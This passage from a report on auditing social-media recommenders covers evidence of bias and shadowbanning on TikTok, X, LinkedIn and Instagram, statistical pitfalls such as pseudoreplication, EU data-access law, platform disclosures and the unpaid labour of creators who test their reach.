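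Over the whole experiment, 87.6% of the jobs recommended to a pair were the same. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less on average and required 0.9% less experience. The advertisements for these jobs were more likely to include words such as "patient" and "careful", or requirements about appearance. Among the jobs that only one member of a pair saw, the pay gap was about 1.5%, but these jobs were a small share of the total.

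The evidence of bias is the consistent direction of the differences, not the 12.4% of jobs that differed, since two men with identical profiles might also have received slightly different lists. The differences appeared at the first login, when the profiles had no history, so Zhang and Kuhn concluded that the boards were using gender directly, which China permits. No individual job seeker could have noticed a gap of 0.2%. The women on LinkedIn tried to run the same kind of test, but each had only one account and had to compare one week with another, while Zhang and Kuhn had 1,120 pairs and could observe both members of a pair at once.

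### Collected data and requested data

Auditors can also scrape public data, which means collecting it automatically. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2026) is based on scraped results from searches for many occupations in a LinkedIn tool that recruiters use to find candidates. This is closer to a creator's situation because the system ranks people. Minority groups were under-represented near the top of the results in many searches. Some groups' positions also changed more from day to day, so a candidate could lose an opportunity if a recruiter returns and finds someone else in that place.

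The researchers had to infer each person's gender and race, and some of those guesses will be wrong. They also warn that some imbalance near the top may be impossible to remove. For example, a group that makes up 4% of the candidates must hold either none of the first ten places or at least one, which is already 10%.

The data that could settle many creators' complaints is not public. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, on what researchers might ask platforms for. Her examples include records of how a platform profiles its users, processes their posts and flags potentially problematic content. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, through Article 40(12) for public data and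 Article 40(4) for non-public data.

The detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). The European Commission (2025) explains that applicants must belong to a research institution, study a "systemic risk" to the EU or the measures against one, and publish their results free of charge. They must also be independent of commercial interests. A creator worried about losing income could hardly apply alone, but could try to interest a university in the question. Because one person's bad month is not a systemic risk, the study would need to address one that is, such as discrimination.

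National regulators had received 49 applications through this route by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Bruns reported that the regulators had not yet approved any.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected request for TikTok data on paid political content, including the company's internal moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, turned them down on five of seven criteria. It found that they had not proved they were researchers, although they worked full time at universities, because their documents were not in one of its official languages. The team now advises applicants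 to treat a request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start.

Public data is easier to get, at least on some platforms. In its decision fining X under the DSA, the Commission found that X had unlawfully restricted researchers' access to public data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision says that platforms may not restrict research through pricing or ban scraping by contract. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* adds that platforms may not refuse people access to public data only because they don't belong to an institution. Independent researchers could therefore qualify, but approval rates vary widely between platforms. Bruns reports that X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters.

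The DSA also requires the largest platforms to have outside auditors check their compliance every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the resulting documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". The documents cover broad risks such as illegal content and threats to free expression, so they are unlikely to answer a creator's question about a particular account. To check specific accusations, creators still depend mostly on auditors who work with public numbers.

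### TikTok after the change of owners

On 22 January 2026, TikTok announced that US investors were taking majority ownership of its American business. Within days, creators reported that videos critical of President Trump or of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, would not post or got no views. Some said TikTok was suppressing videos about Alex Pretti, a protester who had been shot in Minneapolis. Others saw much less politics in their For You feeds. Many suspected that the new owners wanted to please the Trump administration. TikTok denied changing anything and blamed a US server outage.

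In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, the political scientist Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven colleagues compared public posts from before and after the takeover. They searched descriptions and metadata for "ice" and for the names of Pretti and Renee Good, another shooting victim. For comparison, they also searched for "trump", "epstein", and two words with no obvious link to politics, "recipe" and "oscar".

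On 25 January, the day of the outage, new posts fell almost to zero for all these words. Posts that mentioned ICE, Pretti or Good recovered about 24 hours later. Total views also fell sharply and then began to recover, for both political and non-political words. A winter storm was causing power cuts across much of the eastern United States at the time, which makes an outage more plausible.

The creators were right that their videos were getting no views, but they had nothing to compare them with. Someone who posted only about politics could not see that recipe videos had also stopped getting views, and a cook with the same problem had little reason to suspect censorship. If TikTok had targeted politics, recipe videos should have kept getting views as normal. A few creators who worked on different subjects could have made a rough version of this comparison within a day by sharing their view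 counts, without any inside access.

Guinaudeau and colleagues do not claim that TikTok left its recommender unchanged. TikTok could have removed or demoted a small number of posts without visibly changing the totals. If one in 50 videos about ICE had lost all its views, and those videos were otherwise typical, the total would have fallen by only 2%.

A keyword search also cannot distinguish a video that attacks ICE from one that defends it. TikTok could have suppressed one side without changing the total much if posts from the other side had increased. The researchers saw only public posts, so they could not check reports that TikTok was blocking the word "epstein" in private chats. They may also have missed censorship of words they did not search for. They could not directly test the complaint about For You feeds either, because they knew how many views posts received but not what any particular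 person saw.

The comparison is good evidence about what happened on 25 January, but much weaker evidence about whether TikTok later treated one political side worse than the other, because testing that requires following accounts on both sides over time.

### The same accounts, every hour

Ibrahim and Girmay chose 67 accounts that had publicly taken a side on immigration enforcement, Trump, or Israel and Palestine. The accounts had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers, and the researchers tried to cover a similar range of sizes on each side. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded the public counts on the accounts' recent videos every hour, collecting 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos, with a median of 99 readings per video.

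Three language models voted on which videos were about one of the topics. The researchers assigned each video to a side based on the account's public position, which they had recorded before collecting any data. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

The answer depended almost entirely on what they counted as one observation:

| Each observation is | p-value, Trump | p-value, Israel and Palestine |
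|---|---|---|
| One hourly reading | Too small for the software to represent | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| One video | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One account | 0.71 | 0.81 |

In the last row, where each account contributes one typical value, the difference in reach between the two sides is well within what chance would produce. Someone who saw only the first row would instead conclude that TikTok was almost certainly giving anti-Trump and pro-Palestine videos less reach.

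Ibrahim and Girmay also report the size of the difference as Cliff's δ, which is the probability that a random account from one side has more reach than a random account from the other, minus the probability that it has less. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither side has an advantage. By account, δ was 0.08 for Trump and 0.06 for Israel and Palestine, so a pro-Trump account would have more reach than an anti-Trump one in about 54% of random pairs, and a pro-Israel account would have more than a pro-Palestine one in about 53%.

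### How hourly readings became false evidence

The first row of the table is a case of pseudoreplication. A video with 10,000 views at noon might have 10,020 an hour later. The second reading adds almost no information about how TikTok treats the video, but a pooled test gives it as much weight as the first.

The design effect measures how much this inflates a sample. If each video has m readings on average, then

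design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in the readings that comes from differences between videos. If readings of the same video were as different from each other as readings of different videos, ρ would be 0 and every reading would count in full. If all readings of a video were identical, ρ would be 1, and a hundred of them would be worth no more than one.

In this study, the 940 videos about the three topics had 173,050 readings, so the average number per video (m) was about 184. Ibrahim and Girmay found that the correlation between readings of the same video (ρ) was 0.98, which gives a design effect of about 180. The 173,050 readings are therefore equivalent to about 960 independent observations, or roughly one per video.

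A p-value is very sensitive to such a mistake. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a sample that looks 180 times too large makes the standard error about 13 times too small. Suppose the gap between two sides is really one standard error, which chance alone would match or exceed about a third of the time. In the pooled test, the same gap would be about 13 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 10⁴⁰ tests.

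Reducing the data to one value per video removes only part of the problem. If one pro-Israel account has an unusually funny presenter and posts 100 popular videos, those videos are good evidence that the account is popular, but they are not 100 separate tests of how TikTok treats pro-Israel accounts. Political side is a property of the account, so the relevant sample sizes were 31 accounts for the Trump comparison and 25 for the Israel and Palestine comparison.

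Accounts that post a lot can also change the apparent size of the gap. For Trump, δ was 0.40 when each video counted separately and 0.08 when each account did. Accounts had between 1 and 164 relevant videos each, so a few prolific ones could have had a large influence on the first figure.

When Ibrahim and Girmay randomly shuffled the political labels among the accounts, their account-level test gave a false alarm only about 4% of the time, but the test that pooled the hourly readings did so 95% of the time. Any random division of a few dozen accounts will leave one group with somewhat more reach, and the pooled test was so sensitive that it flagged nearly all of these chance differences as significant.

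Published research can contain a milder version of this error. Ibrahim and Girmay cite an audit of TikTok videos from the Israeli-Palestinian fighting of May 2021 that treated 318 videos as independent even when they came from the same account. They also criticise a widely circulated report that compared the total number of posts under 60 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram without giving a measure of uncertainty or adjusting for the platforms' different ages or audiences.

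### Differences that had nothing to do with politics

Even a correct count of observations would not make the two sides comparable. Ibrahim and Girmay found three confounders, all of which differed sharply between the sides on Israel and Palestine.

The first was account size. The typical pro-Palestine account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and views do not rise in proportion to followers. In the Trump data, an account with ten times as many followers got about 5.4 times as many views, so its views per follower were 46% lower. In the Israel-Palestine data, views hardly rose with followers. Dividing views by followers therefore made the larger pro-Palestine accounts look suppressed.

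The videos also differed in age, so the older ones had more time to collect views. When the researchers first recorded them, the typical pro-Israel video was 128 hours old, while the typical pro-Palestine video was less than an hour old.

Finally, the pro-Palestine accounts posted mostly in Arabic, and the pro-Israel accounts rarely did. A difference in reach could therefore come from the number of Arabic speakers on TikTok or from how the system handles Arabic, rather than from the politics of the videos. When the researchers looked only at English videos, they again found no significant difference in reach.

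### What the audit could have missed

The results do not show that TikTok treated the two sides equally. With so few accounts, Ibrahim and Girmay could rule out only differences larger than a δ of about 0.5. At that δ, if one account were picked at random from each side, the account from the favored side would have more reach about 75% of the time.

A smaller δ can still matter to a creator. Suppose the natural logarithm of accounts' typical reach has a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples for posts. If TikTok halved the reach of every account on one side, δ would be about 0.38. In Ibrahim and Girmay's power analysis, the test had only a 63 to 70% chance of detecting a δ of 0.5, so its chance of detecting 0.38 was lower.

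They also compared individual videos, adjusting for followers and age and allowing for correlation between videos from the same account. Pro-Trump videos got about 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 6 times. For pro-Israel videos, the estimate was about 1.6 times, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to more than 5 times. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a large one.

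The study is least informative about immigration enforcement, the subject of many of the complaints in January. Only 11 of the accounts chosen for their position on the subject posted about it in those weeks, with 21 videos in total. Ibrahim and Girmay report the result but draw no conclusion from it.

Occasional demotion would also be hard to detect. The researchers summarised each account by the median of its videos, so TikTok could have demoted one video in ten with little effect on that number. They say they do not claim to identify the demotion of individual posts.

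They also could not separate demotion from audience behaviour. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestine videos got more likes, shares and saves per view (δ = 0.51 and 0.64). Ibrahim and Girmay think an engaged audience explains this better than suppression does. But if TikTok rewards engagement, one might expect these videos to have had more reach too, and they did not. The engagement figures cannot show whether TikTok demoted the videos, because TikTok also chose who saw them.

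Ibrahim and Girmay cite a study by Huszár and colleagues (2022), who used an experiment inside Twitter to compare users with the ranking algorithm to a randomly chosen group without it. The algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, and random assignment let the researchers attribute that amplification to the algorithm. But when they looked at individual politicians, they found no significant link between a politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified them.

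### When auditors repeat an audit

A formal method also does not guarantee that others can confirm the result. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to reproduce two audits of what influences the For You feed. The work took five months and about nine months of one person's time in total.

Some of the trouble came from the original audits. One audit's published code was missing essential parts, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long the bots should watch a video. In some of the earlier work, the bots had watched videos that matched their supposed interests for less time than other videos, which would have given TikTok the wrong signal.

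TikTok had also changed, with advertisements now making up about a quarter of what the bots saw and livestreams about a twentieth. Its web pages changed structure several times during the study, and each change could break the software. TikTok banned five bots during the experiment and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to drop the country from the study.

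The most worrying problem emerged only after the experiment, when the researchers used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of the bots' activity. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. TikTok's recommender may therefore never have received those likes and follows. If so, it had no record of the difference between the bots that liked videos and the bots the researchers compared them with.

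The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video mattered more. TikTok may have changed its algorithm in the roughly three years since the first of those audits, but the missing follows could also explain the difference.

The results also depended on the measure used. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags on videos shown to bots in the United States with those shown to bots in other countries. By a strict measure, most of the foreign feeds were only about a tenth as similar to the American feeds as the American feeds were to each other. By a looser measure, the similarity was around 65%, compared with 80 to 90% among the American feeds. Location appears to decide almost everything by the first measure, but to have a moderate influence by the second.

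Audits of political content disagree too. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 sock puppets in September 2025 and January 2026, using a language model to make the accounts' choices. The accounts' feeds on US politics drifted towards videos opposed to the right, whereas earlier audits, including some from the 2024 election, had found that TikTok pushed users towards right-leaning videos.

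Both findings could be correct for their dates. By 2025 the political situation had changed, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the country may explain the drift. The audits also used different accounts and methods. Pecher and colleagues ran their accounts through TikTok's website, where likes may not have affected recommendations, although watching a video in full probably did. A creator who cites one of these audits as proof that TikTok favours a side should at least say when the researchers collected the data.

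*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) addresses some of these weaknesses by testing TikTok's mobile app instead of its website and by cloning its sock puppets. The researchers build up an account's history, then copy the account and have each copy use a different control, such as the "Not Interested" button. Because the copies share a history, earlier behavior cannot explain why their feeds diverge, but chance still can. Some copies therefore need to behave identically to show how much feeds vary by chance. In Mosnar and colleagues' study, two bots that behaved identically at the same time had feeds with an average similarity of only 10%.

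### End-user audits and formal audits compared

The table describes typical cases. A well-run register of creators' tests would have some of the strengths in the right-hand column, and a careless formal audit would have some of the weaknesses in the left.

| | End-user audit | Formal external audit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Something odd that a user noticed, often because of earlier experience of prejudice | Earlier research, the law and the news, and sometimes users' complaints |
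| Access | The creator's own statistics, notices from the platform, and what a second account can see | Test accounts and public data, and occasionally source code or internal records |
| Sample | Often one account, or volunteers who already suspect a problem | From dozens of accounts to millions, though rarely a random sample of all users |
| Control | Weak when a creator compares one week with another, strong when only one phrase in a form changes or a coin decides the order | Strong with cloned or paired accounts, weaker when researchers only observe public counts |
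| Speed | Minutes for a visibility check, months for a proper test of reach | Usually months, and longer if the auditors need a platform's internal data |
| Repeatability | Easy for simple checks, but creators seldom record a reach test in enough detail | Possible if auditors publish their code and data, but expensive, and the platform may have changed |
| Blind spots | Normal variation in views, other people's posts, and tests that found nothing and went unreported | Problems that only the affected users would notice, the reactions of real audiences, and effects too small for the sample |

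## What platforms say and disclose

Platforms have records that creators and most auditors never see, such as how often the system considered a post for recommendation and how it ranked the post each time. A company's statements about its recommender are therefore evidence for or against a creator's hypothesis, even though the company has an interest in what people believe. These statements are stronger evidence when they are specific enough for an outsider to check.

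### What a denial is worth

In February 2020 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told users that shadowbanning was "not a thing". Ten months earlier, Instagram had announced that it would keep posts it considered inappropriate out of the Explore page and hashtag pages, even if they broke none of its rules. Creators who thought their posts were missing from those pages could well have been right.

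Kelley Cotter used Mosseri's words as the title of a 2021 study of the dispute. She interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and read what others wrote online. Because only the company can inspect its algorithm, people tend to treat the company as the authority on what the algorithm does. Cotter argues that a company can exploit this authority to make users doubt sound observations without offering evidence of its own, which she calls black box gaslighting. This also protects the company from criticism, since journalists and regulators can easily dismiss people who seem not to understand the system.

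A platform's denial can also be true. Platforms often blame a fall in reach on technical faults or unengaging posts, and both are common. TikTok blamed a server outage for the missing views of January 2026, and that explanation was consistent with the figures for recipe videos as well as political ones. Cotter's argument is a reason not to abandon an observation merely because a company rejects it, but it is not evidence that the observation is correct.

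A flat denial is weak evidence if the platform would issue it whether or not it was true, as Instagram might when accused of demoting someone's posts. TikTok's claim about the outage was more useful because evidence could have disproved it. LinkedIn's reply to the women who changed their gender settings falls in between, since it made a definite claim about the system that outsiders had no way to check.

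A denial of shadowbanning can mislead if the platform defines the term narrowly. Fortune (2023) quotes Twitter's old definition as "deliberately making someone's content undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it" without that person's knowledge. Under this definition, Twitter could secretly hide a post from everyone except the author's followers and still truthfully deny shadowbanning. A creator will learn more by asking whether the platform has excluded a particular post from search or recommendations.

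Adea Danielle, a trans creator on TikTok, saw her follower count stick at 500,000. People told her they were seeing fewer of her videos, and TikTok then locked her out of her account. After BuzzFeed covered the story, TikTok restored the account and said it does not remove content or accounts because of gender identity, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Why marginalized creators are feeling invisible online*. TikTok's statement did not address whether it had shown her videos to fewer people.

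A company's explanation sometimes makes a creator's own test more informative. TikTok gave Fast Company Middle East a more detailed account of why its Marketplace form had refused Ziggi Tyler's phrases about Black people. It said the filter had detected "die" in the word "audience" in Tyler's profile, and had treated the combination of "die", "Black" and "people" as hate speech. If that was the cause, the same phrases should have passed in a profile without "audience". Tyler could have checked this quickly if TikTok had told him before it fixed the filter.

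### TikTok's admission in 2019

The clearest case of a platform confirming creators' suspicions began in December 2019, when the German news site Netzpolitik.org published leaked details of TikTok's moderation rules. Under these rules, moderators had to look for people who might be bullied because of a physical or mental condition, such as facial disfigurement, autism or Down syndrome. Moderators could restrict these people's videos to the country where they were posted. For users TikTok considered especially vulnerable, the rules kept a video out of the For You feed once it passed a threshold of between 6,000 and 10,000 views. A list of affected accounts included fat and LGBTQ users.

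TikTok confirmed that it had limited these users' reach. It said the policy had been a blunt, temporary response to bullying, well intended but wrong. The stated motive matters for judging the company, but it doesn't change how many views these users lost or the fact that TikTok had not told them. TikTok had also hidden these users instead of acting against the bullies.

This is much stronger evidence than a denial because TikTok's account matched the documents and embarrassed the company. The documents also described an effect that creators could have looked for. If an account's median video gets 3,000 views and the natural logarithm of its views has a standard deviation of 1, about 11% of its videos should pass 10,000 views. The chance that none of 50 videos would do so is about one in 400, so a creator with that record would have had good reason to suspect a ceiling.

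The admission makes later accusations somewhat more plausible, since it shows that TikTok had secretly limited people's reach because of who they were. But the admission, like the rules The Intercept published a few months later, concerned human moderators, not the ranking model.

### What X's code can and cannot settle

X has disclosed more about its recommender than most of its competitors have. It first published part of the code in 2023, when Elon Musk promised regular updates. Social Media Today notes that X did not keep that promise, although it published new versions in 2025 and January 2026.

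John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the January version "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. He objected that the release gave the impression that outsiders could use it for auditing when "that's not really possible at all". X had left out the weights for different reactions and information about the data it had used to train its model.

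Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at a German media institute, further objected in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that a model can learn a preference that doesn't appear in the code. If angry posts attract many replies, a model trained on past reactions will learn to promote them, and whichever political side posts more of them will benefit, even if the code contains no rule about politics.

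On 13 August 2026 X published a fuller version. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that it included working weights and the code that filters posts. The weight for copying a post's link, for instance, is 40 times the weight for liking it. Creators can easily misread that number, because the system multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of the reaction. If the model predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link, the two add the same amount to the score.

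A post's reach does not change in proportion to its score. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that their reach could have risen by less than two times or more than four. A higher score adds little reach to a post that was already at the top of most feeds, but it can add a great deal to one that was just below the cut-off.

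The August release also shows what can make a post ineligible for recommendation. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) lists labels for spam, violence, impersonation, hateful content and several kinds of sexual content. Another label, for "civic integrity", can confine a post to its author's profile after a user reports it, though X says it reserves this for critical cases. Begeek found nothing in the code that clearly concerned political views.

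This fits X's statement that it does not limit posts because of their authors' opinions, but it does not show that the feed is politically neutral. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues found that X's algorithm showed users more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets (summarised in Nature Asia, 2026). Their experiment took place in 2023, so it does not test the new code, but it shows why creators should check what a system does as well as what its rules allow.

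To prevent manipulation, X still withholds some details, including the instructions Grok uses to classify posts, the trained values of the live ranking model, and several of the cut-offs for labels. Because of these gaps, a creator who finds no relevant rule in the code has little evidence that none exists, though finding one is good evidence that it does.

Few creators will read X's code themselves. onyxdigital, a blogger who examined the August release, says it has 370,523 lines and notes that the most widely shared summary came from Grok. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, suggested that users give the code and their account data to a language model and ask what affects their posts. A model can find a rule quickly, and the creator can check that the rule is in the code. But the model cannot calculate a post's actual score without values that X has not published.

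### Under the Hood

Along with the August code, X announced a report called Under the Hood. In the announcement, which Social Media Today quotes, X said that users should be able to find out on their own whether it was holding back their posts. Musk had already written in late 2022 that a coming update would tell users whether Twitter had shadowbanned them, why, and how to appeal.

The first version was a test with randomly chosen accounts. It gave monthly totals in a JSON file, a format easier for programs to read than for people. The file named and described each label and gave its effect. In an example from Begeek, two posts had labels for sexual content that hid them from minors and from people who did not follow the account. The file did not identify the posts, so the account's owner could not tell what had triggered the labels.

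In September X began showing users whether it had withheld a post in a country after a legal demand, and in which country (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*). Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026) points out that this lets users distinguish a legal restriction from an unexplained fall in views. For example, if an activist with readers in Turkey and Germany loses most of the Turkish ones, and X lists a legal demand from Turkey, the activist no longer needs to wonder whether the ranking model is demoting the subject.

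On 30 October X began to name the labelled posts, but only when they make up less than 5% of an account's posts that month. One post in 20 is exactly 5%, so an account needs at least 21 posts in a month before X will name even one. The minimum for a report is ten posts, so an account with between 10 and 20 can get a report but no named posts.

The threshold applies to each label separately. If an account publishes 100 posts, and X labels four as spam and four others as violent, the report will name all eight. If X labels five as spam, the report will name none of those five. A plausible reason for withholding details from accounts with many labels is that spammers could use them to avoid detection. Roboin Blog suggested this reason for the earlier version, which named no posts.

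Totals can still help a creator test a hypothesis. If a creator publishes 30 posts about a war and 10 about cooking in one month, and the report shows 25 posts labelled for violence, X must have labelled at least 15 of the war posts, even if it labelled every cooking post. Such a test should stay within one calendar month, and the creator can expect to wait for the result. The July report that Roboin Blog examined was dated 8 August, so it could not show whether any restriction was still in force.

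### What a clean report proves

A report with no labels and no legal restrictions is good evidence that, during that month, X did not attach any of the labels it discloses. It is not proof, because X describes the report as "best-effort". The report also doesn't show how the ranking model scored the posts.

A creator whose views have fallen might consider three explanations equally likely: a label, a lower ranking, or bad luck. If the report misses 5% of the labels X attaches and never shows a label that isn't there, a clean report lowers the probability of a label from 33% to about 2% and raises the probabilities of lower ranking and bad luck to about 49% each. The creator still can't tell from the report which of those two is more likely.

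X's help page gives other reasons why a post without a label might reach fewer people. X runs experiments that can limit the reach of certain posts, and it says technical faults can stop posts from appearing. Readers can also turn on a search setting that removes potentially sensitive posts and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

Under the Hood may have a more serious gap. *Demoted, but not labelled*, by onyxdigital, traces what happens in the August code when X's software classifies a reply as coordinated spam. The program exempts some accounts from the label but still gives their replies a ranking score of zero. If the live system works the same way, X could push an exempt account's reply to the bottom of a conversation without leaving a label for Under the Hood to show. This part of the code deals with replies, so it would not explain why ordinary posts lost reach.

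A report that contains labels shows that X restricted something, but not that X was biased. A creator with only one report cannot tell whether 0.5% of posts being labelled is high or low. Creators could find out by pooling their reports, which is easier than pooling screenshots because the files all have the same format. If they found that X labelled one group's posts as spam twice as often as another's, they would next check whether the groups posted similar things.

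### Status pages on other platforms

Instagram, TikTok and YouTube also tell creators about some restrictions. Since December 2022, Instagram's Account Status page has shown professional accounts whether their posts are eligible for recommendation to non-followers. If they are not, the owner can edit or delete the posts responsible, or ask for a review. TikTok's Account Check, introduced in 2024, covers the account and its latest 30 posts. YouTube Studio lists strikes against the channel and marks videos that have age, copyright or advertising restrictions.

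| Platform | What a creator can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| X | Labels and legal restrictions from the previous month, sometimes by post | Ranking scores, experiments and current restrictions |
| Instagram | Whether posts are eligible for recommendation to non-followers | How highly Instagram ranks eligible posts |
| TikTok | The standing of the account and recent posts, and notices about For You eligibility | How highly TikTok ranks eligible posts |
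| YouTube | Strikes, and restrictions on each video | Whether YouTube recommends a video less because it considers it "borderline" |

YouTube announced in 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline content", its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules. A video can fall under this policy even if YouTube Studio shows no restriction on it. Unlike X's report, Studio does show how many times YouTube displayed a video's thumbnail. If that number has halved while the share of people who click has stayed the same, the title and thumbnail are less likely to be the problem.

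Published rules are another kind of disclosure, but companies can change them. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* describe what Facebook demotes and include a log of changes. In July 2025 Meta removed fourteen guidelines, including those on unoriginal news articles, suspicious virality and posts by people who repeatedly break its rules. Meta may have stopped these demotions or only stopped disclosing them. It is plausible that it stopped many of them, because it had said that January that it was getting rid of most demotions of posts that its systems only predicted might break the rules.

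Meta gave a different reason for removing the guideline on comments that people are likely to report or hide, saying that it now takes a personalised approach to ranking them. Such comments may therefore still rank lower for some readers. The log is useful to creators who want to check a suspicion about past events. For example, a creator who believed in 2024 that Facebook was limiting their new posts because of old violations could have pointed to a published rule, but would need other evidence to support the same claim now.

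### The right to reasons in Europe

European Union law requires platforms to explain some demotions. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform must give a user "clear and specific" reasons when it restricts the visibility of their content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. These restrictions include demotion, and the law's introductory text mentions shadowbanning by name. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the rule or law it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can contest the decision.

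This is more than Under the Hood provides. A monthly total may arrive weeks after the restriction, and a line saying that software detected possible spam does not include the facts that led to that conclusion. X promises to put notices on posts whose visibility it limits for breaking its rules and to allow appeals, but that does not help someone whose post it demoted without a notice.

The Article 17 duty applies only when a platform has decided that a post breaks a rule. It does not apply when a ranking model shows a post to few people because it predicts that few will like it. Article 27 requires platforms to publish the main criteria their recommenders use, but it does not entitle a creator to learn why a particular post ranked low. The law therefore helps creators who suspect a moderation rule much more than those who suspect that ranking relies on a proxy or reflects viewers' prejudices.

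Platforms may want to withhold their reasons so that spammers cannot exploit them. Article 17 exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, but not everything a platform would prefer to keep secret. onyxdigital notes that the Act's explicit exception for security is in its rules on researchers' access to data. In January 2026, the European Commission extended an open investigation to cover the risks of X's recommender.

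Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher and paying X subscriber, tested these rights in court. In October 2023, X made Mekić's account harder for other people to find and did not properly explain why. Mekić sued. X eventually explained that its automated systems had restricted the account over a post about the European Commission's proposed law against online child sexual abuse material. Those systems are meant to find people who share such material, but Mekić had been discussing the law.

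The Amsterdam District Court ruled for Mekić in two cases in July 2024. In one, it found that X had broken its contract and had failed to give the reasons the Digital Services Act requires. It also held that X could not rely on a clause in its terms that let it limit a consumer's access at will. In the other, under European data protection law, the court treated the shadowban as an automated decision that significantly affected Mekić, who used X for work. It ordered X to provide information about how the decision was made.

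The rulings confirmed that X had restricted Mekić's account and owed him an explanation, but they did not find that X had punished him for a political opinion. X's explanation suggested that a filter had mistaken a discussion of abuse material for the material itself. Someone who lost visibility after criticising a proposed law could easily have suspected political punishment, and a search from a second account would have looked the same whether the cause was punishment or a filter error.

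## Ethics, costs and legal risks

Danny Mekić had to sue X to get a proper explanation of why it had restricted his account. Most creators try to find out why they were restricted on their own, without pay.

### Who pays for the testing

Kojah and colleagues interviewed eight creators, seven of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. All eight belonged to marginalised groups and believed that a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year. They describe three kinds of unpaid work. Mental and emotional labour includes planning each post around unexplained rules. Misdirected labour is tailoring posts to the algorithm, such as posting a selfie because Instagram supposedly favours faces. Community labour is swapping tips and statistics with other creators and promoting one another's posts.

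One pole dancer wore leggings in her TikTok videos to comply with the rules on nudity, although they made it harder for her to move. Another creator gave up on TikTok because her videos kept getting about 200 views each, even though she had more than 10,000 followers. Participants said they reached fewer customers and lost earnings, and one wrote of feeling "unworthy of being seen and heard".

For *Platform governance at the margins* (2022), Duffy and Meisner interviewed 30 creators, mostly from marginalised groups or stigmatised genres. Greg, a voice actor, had spent "countless hours" learning what gets engagement on TikTok. After repeated penalties for videos about race and politics, he had more or less stopped making them. For *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025), Williams, Chen and colleagues interviewed ten Black women and non-binary people who post on TikTok. One said that worrying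 about the algorithm, the timing and the caption made her anxious about posting. Another sometimes felt like an impostor when a video she thought was good reached few people.

These studies cannot show how common such burdens are, because the researchers looked for people who had already had trouble with a platform. The studies also cannot show that the platforms treated these people worse because of who they were. Duffy and Meisner focused on disadvantaged groups only after their first interviews, in which many kinds of creators said they felt unfairly targeted. The time spent and the worry are real even if the platform did nothing.

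Platforms could do some of this work much more easily. A company knows whether it has labelled a post, while thousands of creators each have to guess. It also earns money from what they publish. The main argument against telling creators is that spammers could also use the answers to change whatever triggered a filter and try again. Kojah and colleagues accept that it can be useful not to notify people who spread harmful content. A creator's test can also look like a spammer's, since both may publish near-copies of a post and change one word at a time. Becca, a sex worker whom Duffy and Meisner interviewed, belonged to a group that shared a tool for estimating whether a platform would flag an image as nudity, and someone posting abusive images could use the same tool.

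This is a good reason to keep the exact workings of a filter secret, but a weaker reason not to tell creators which of their posts a platform has hidden and under which rule. A spammer with hundreds of accounts can often work that out by trial and error, but a creator with one account usually can't.

Creators can reduce the work of testing by sharing what they find. One participant in Kojah and colleagues' study saw that other artists' published statistics showed the same trend as hers, and concluded from this that Instagram had not shadowbanned her.

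### Deceiving the platform and deceiving viewers

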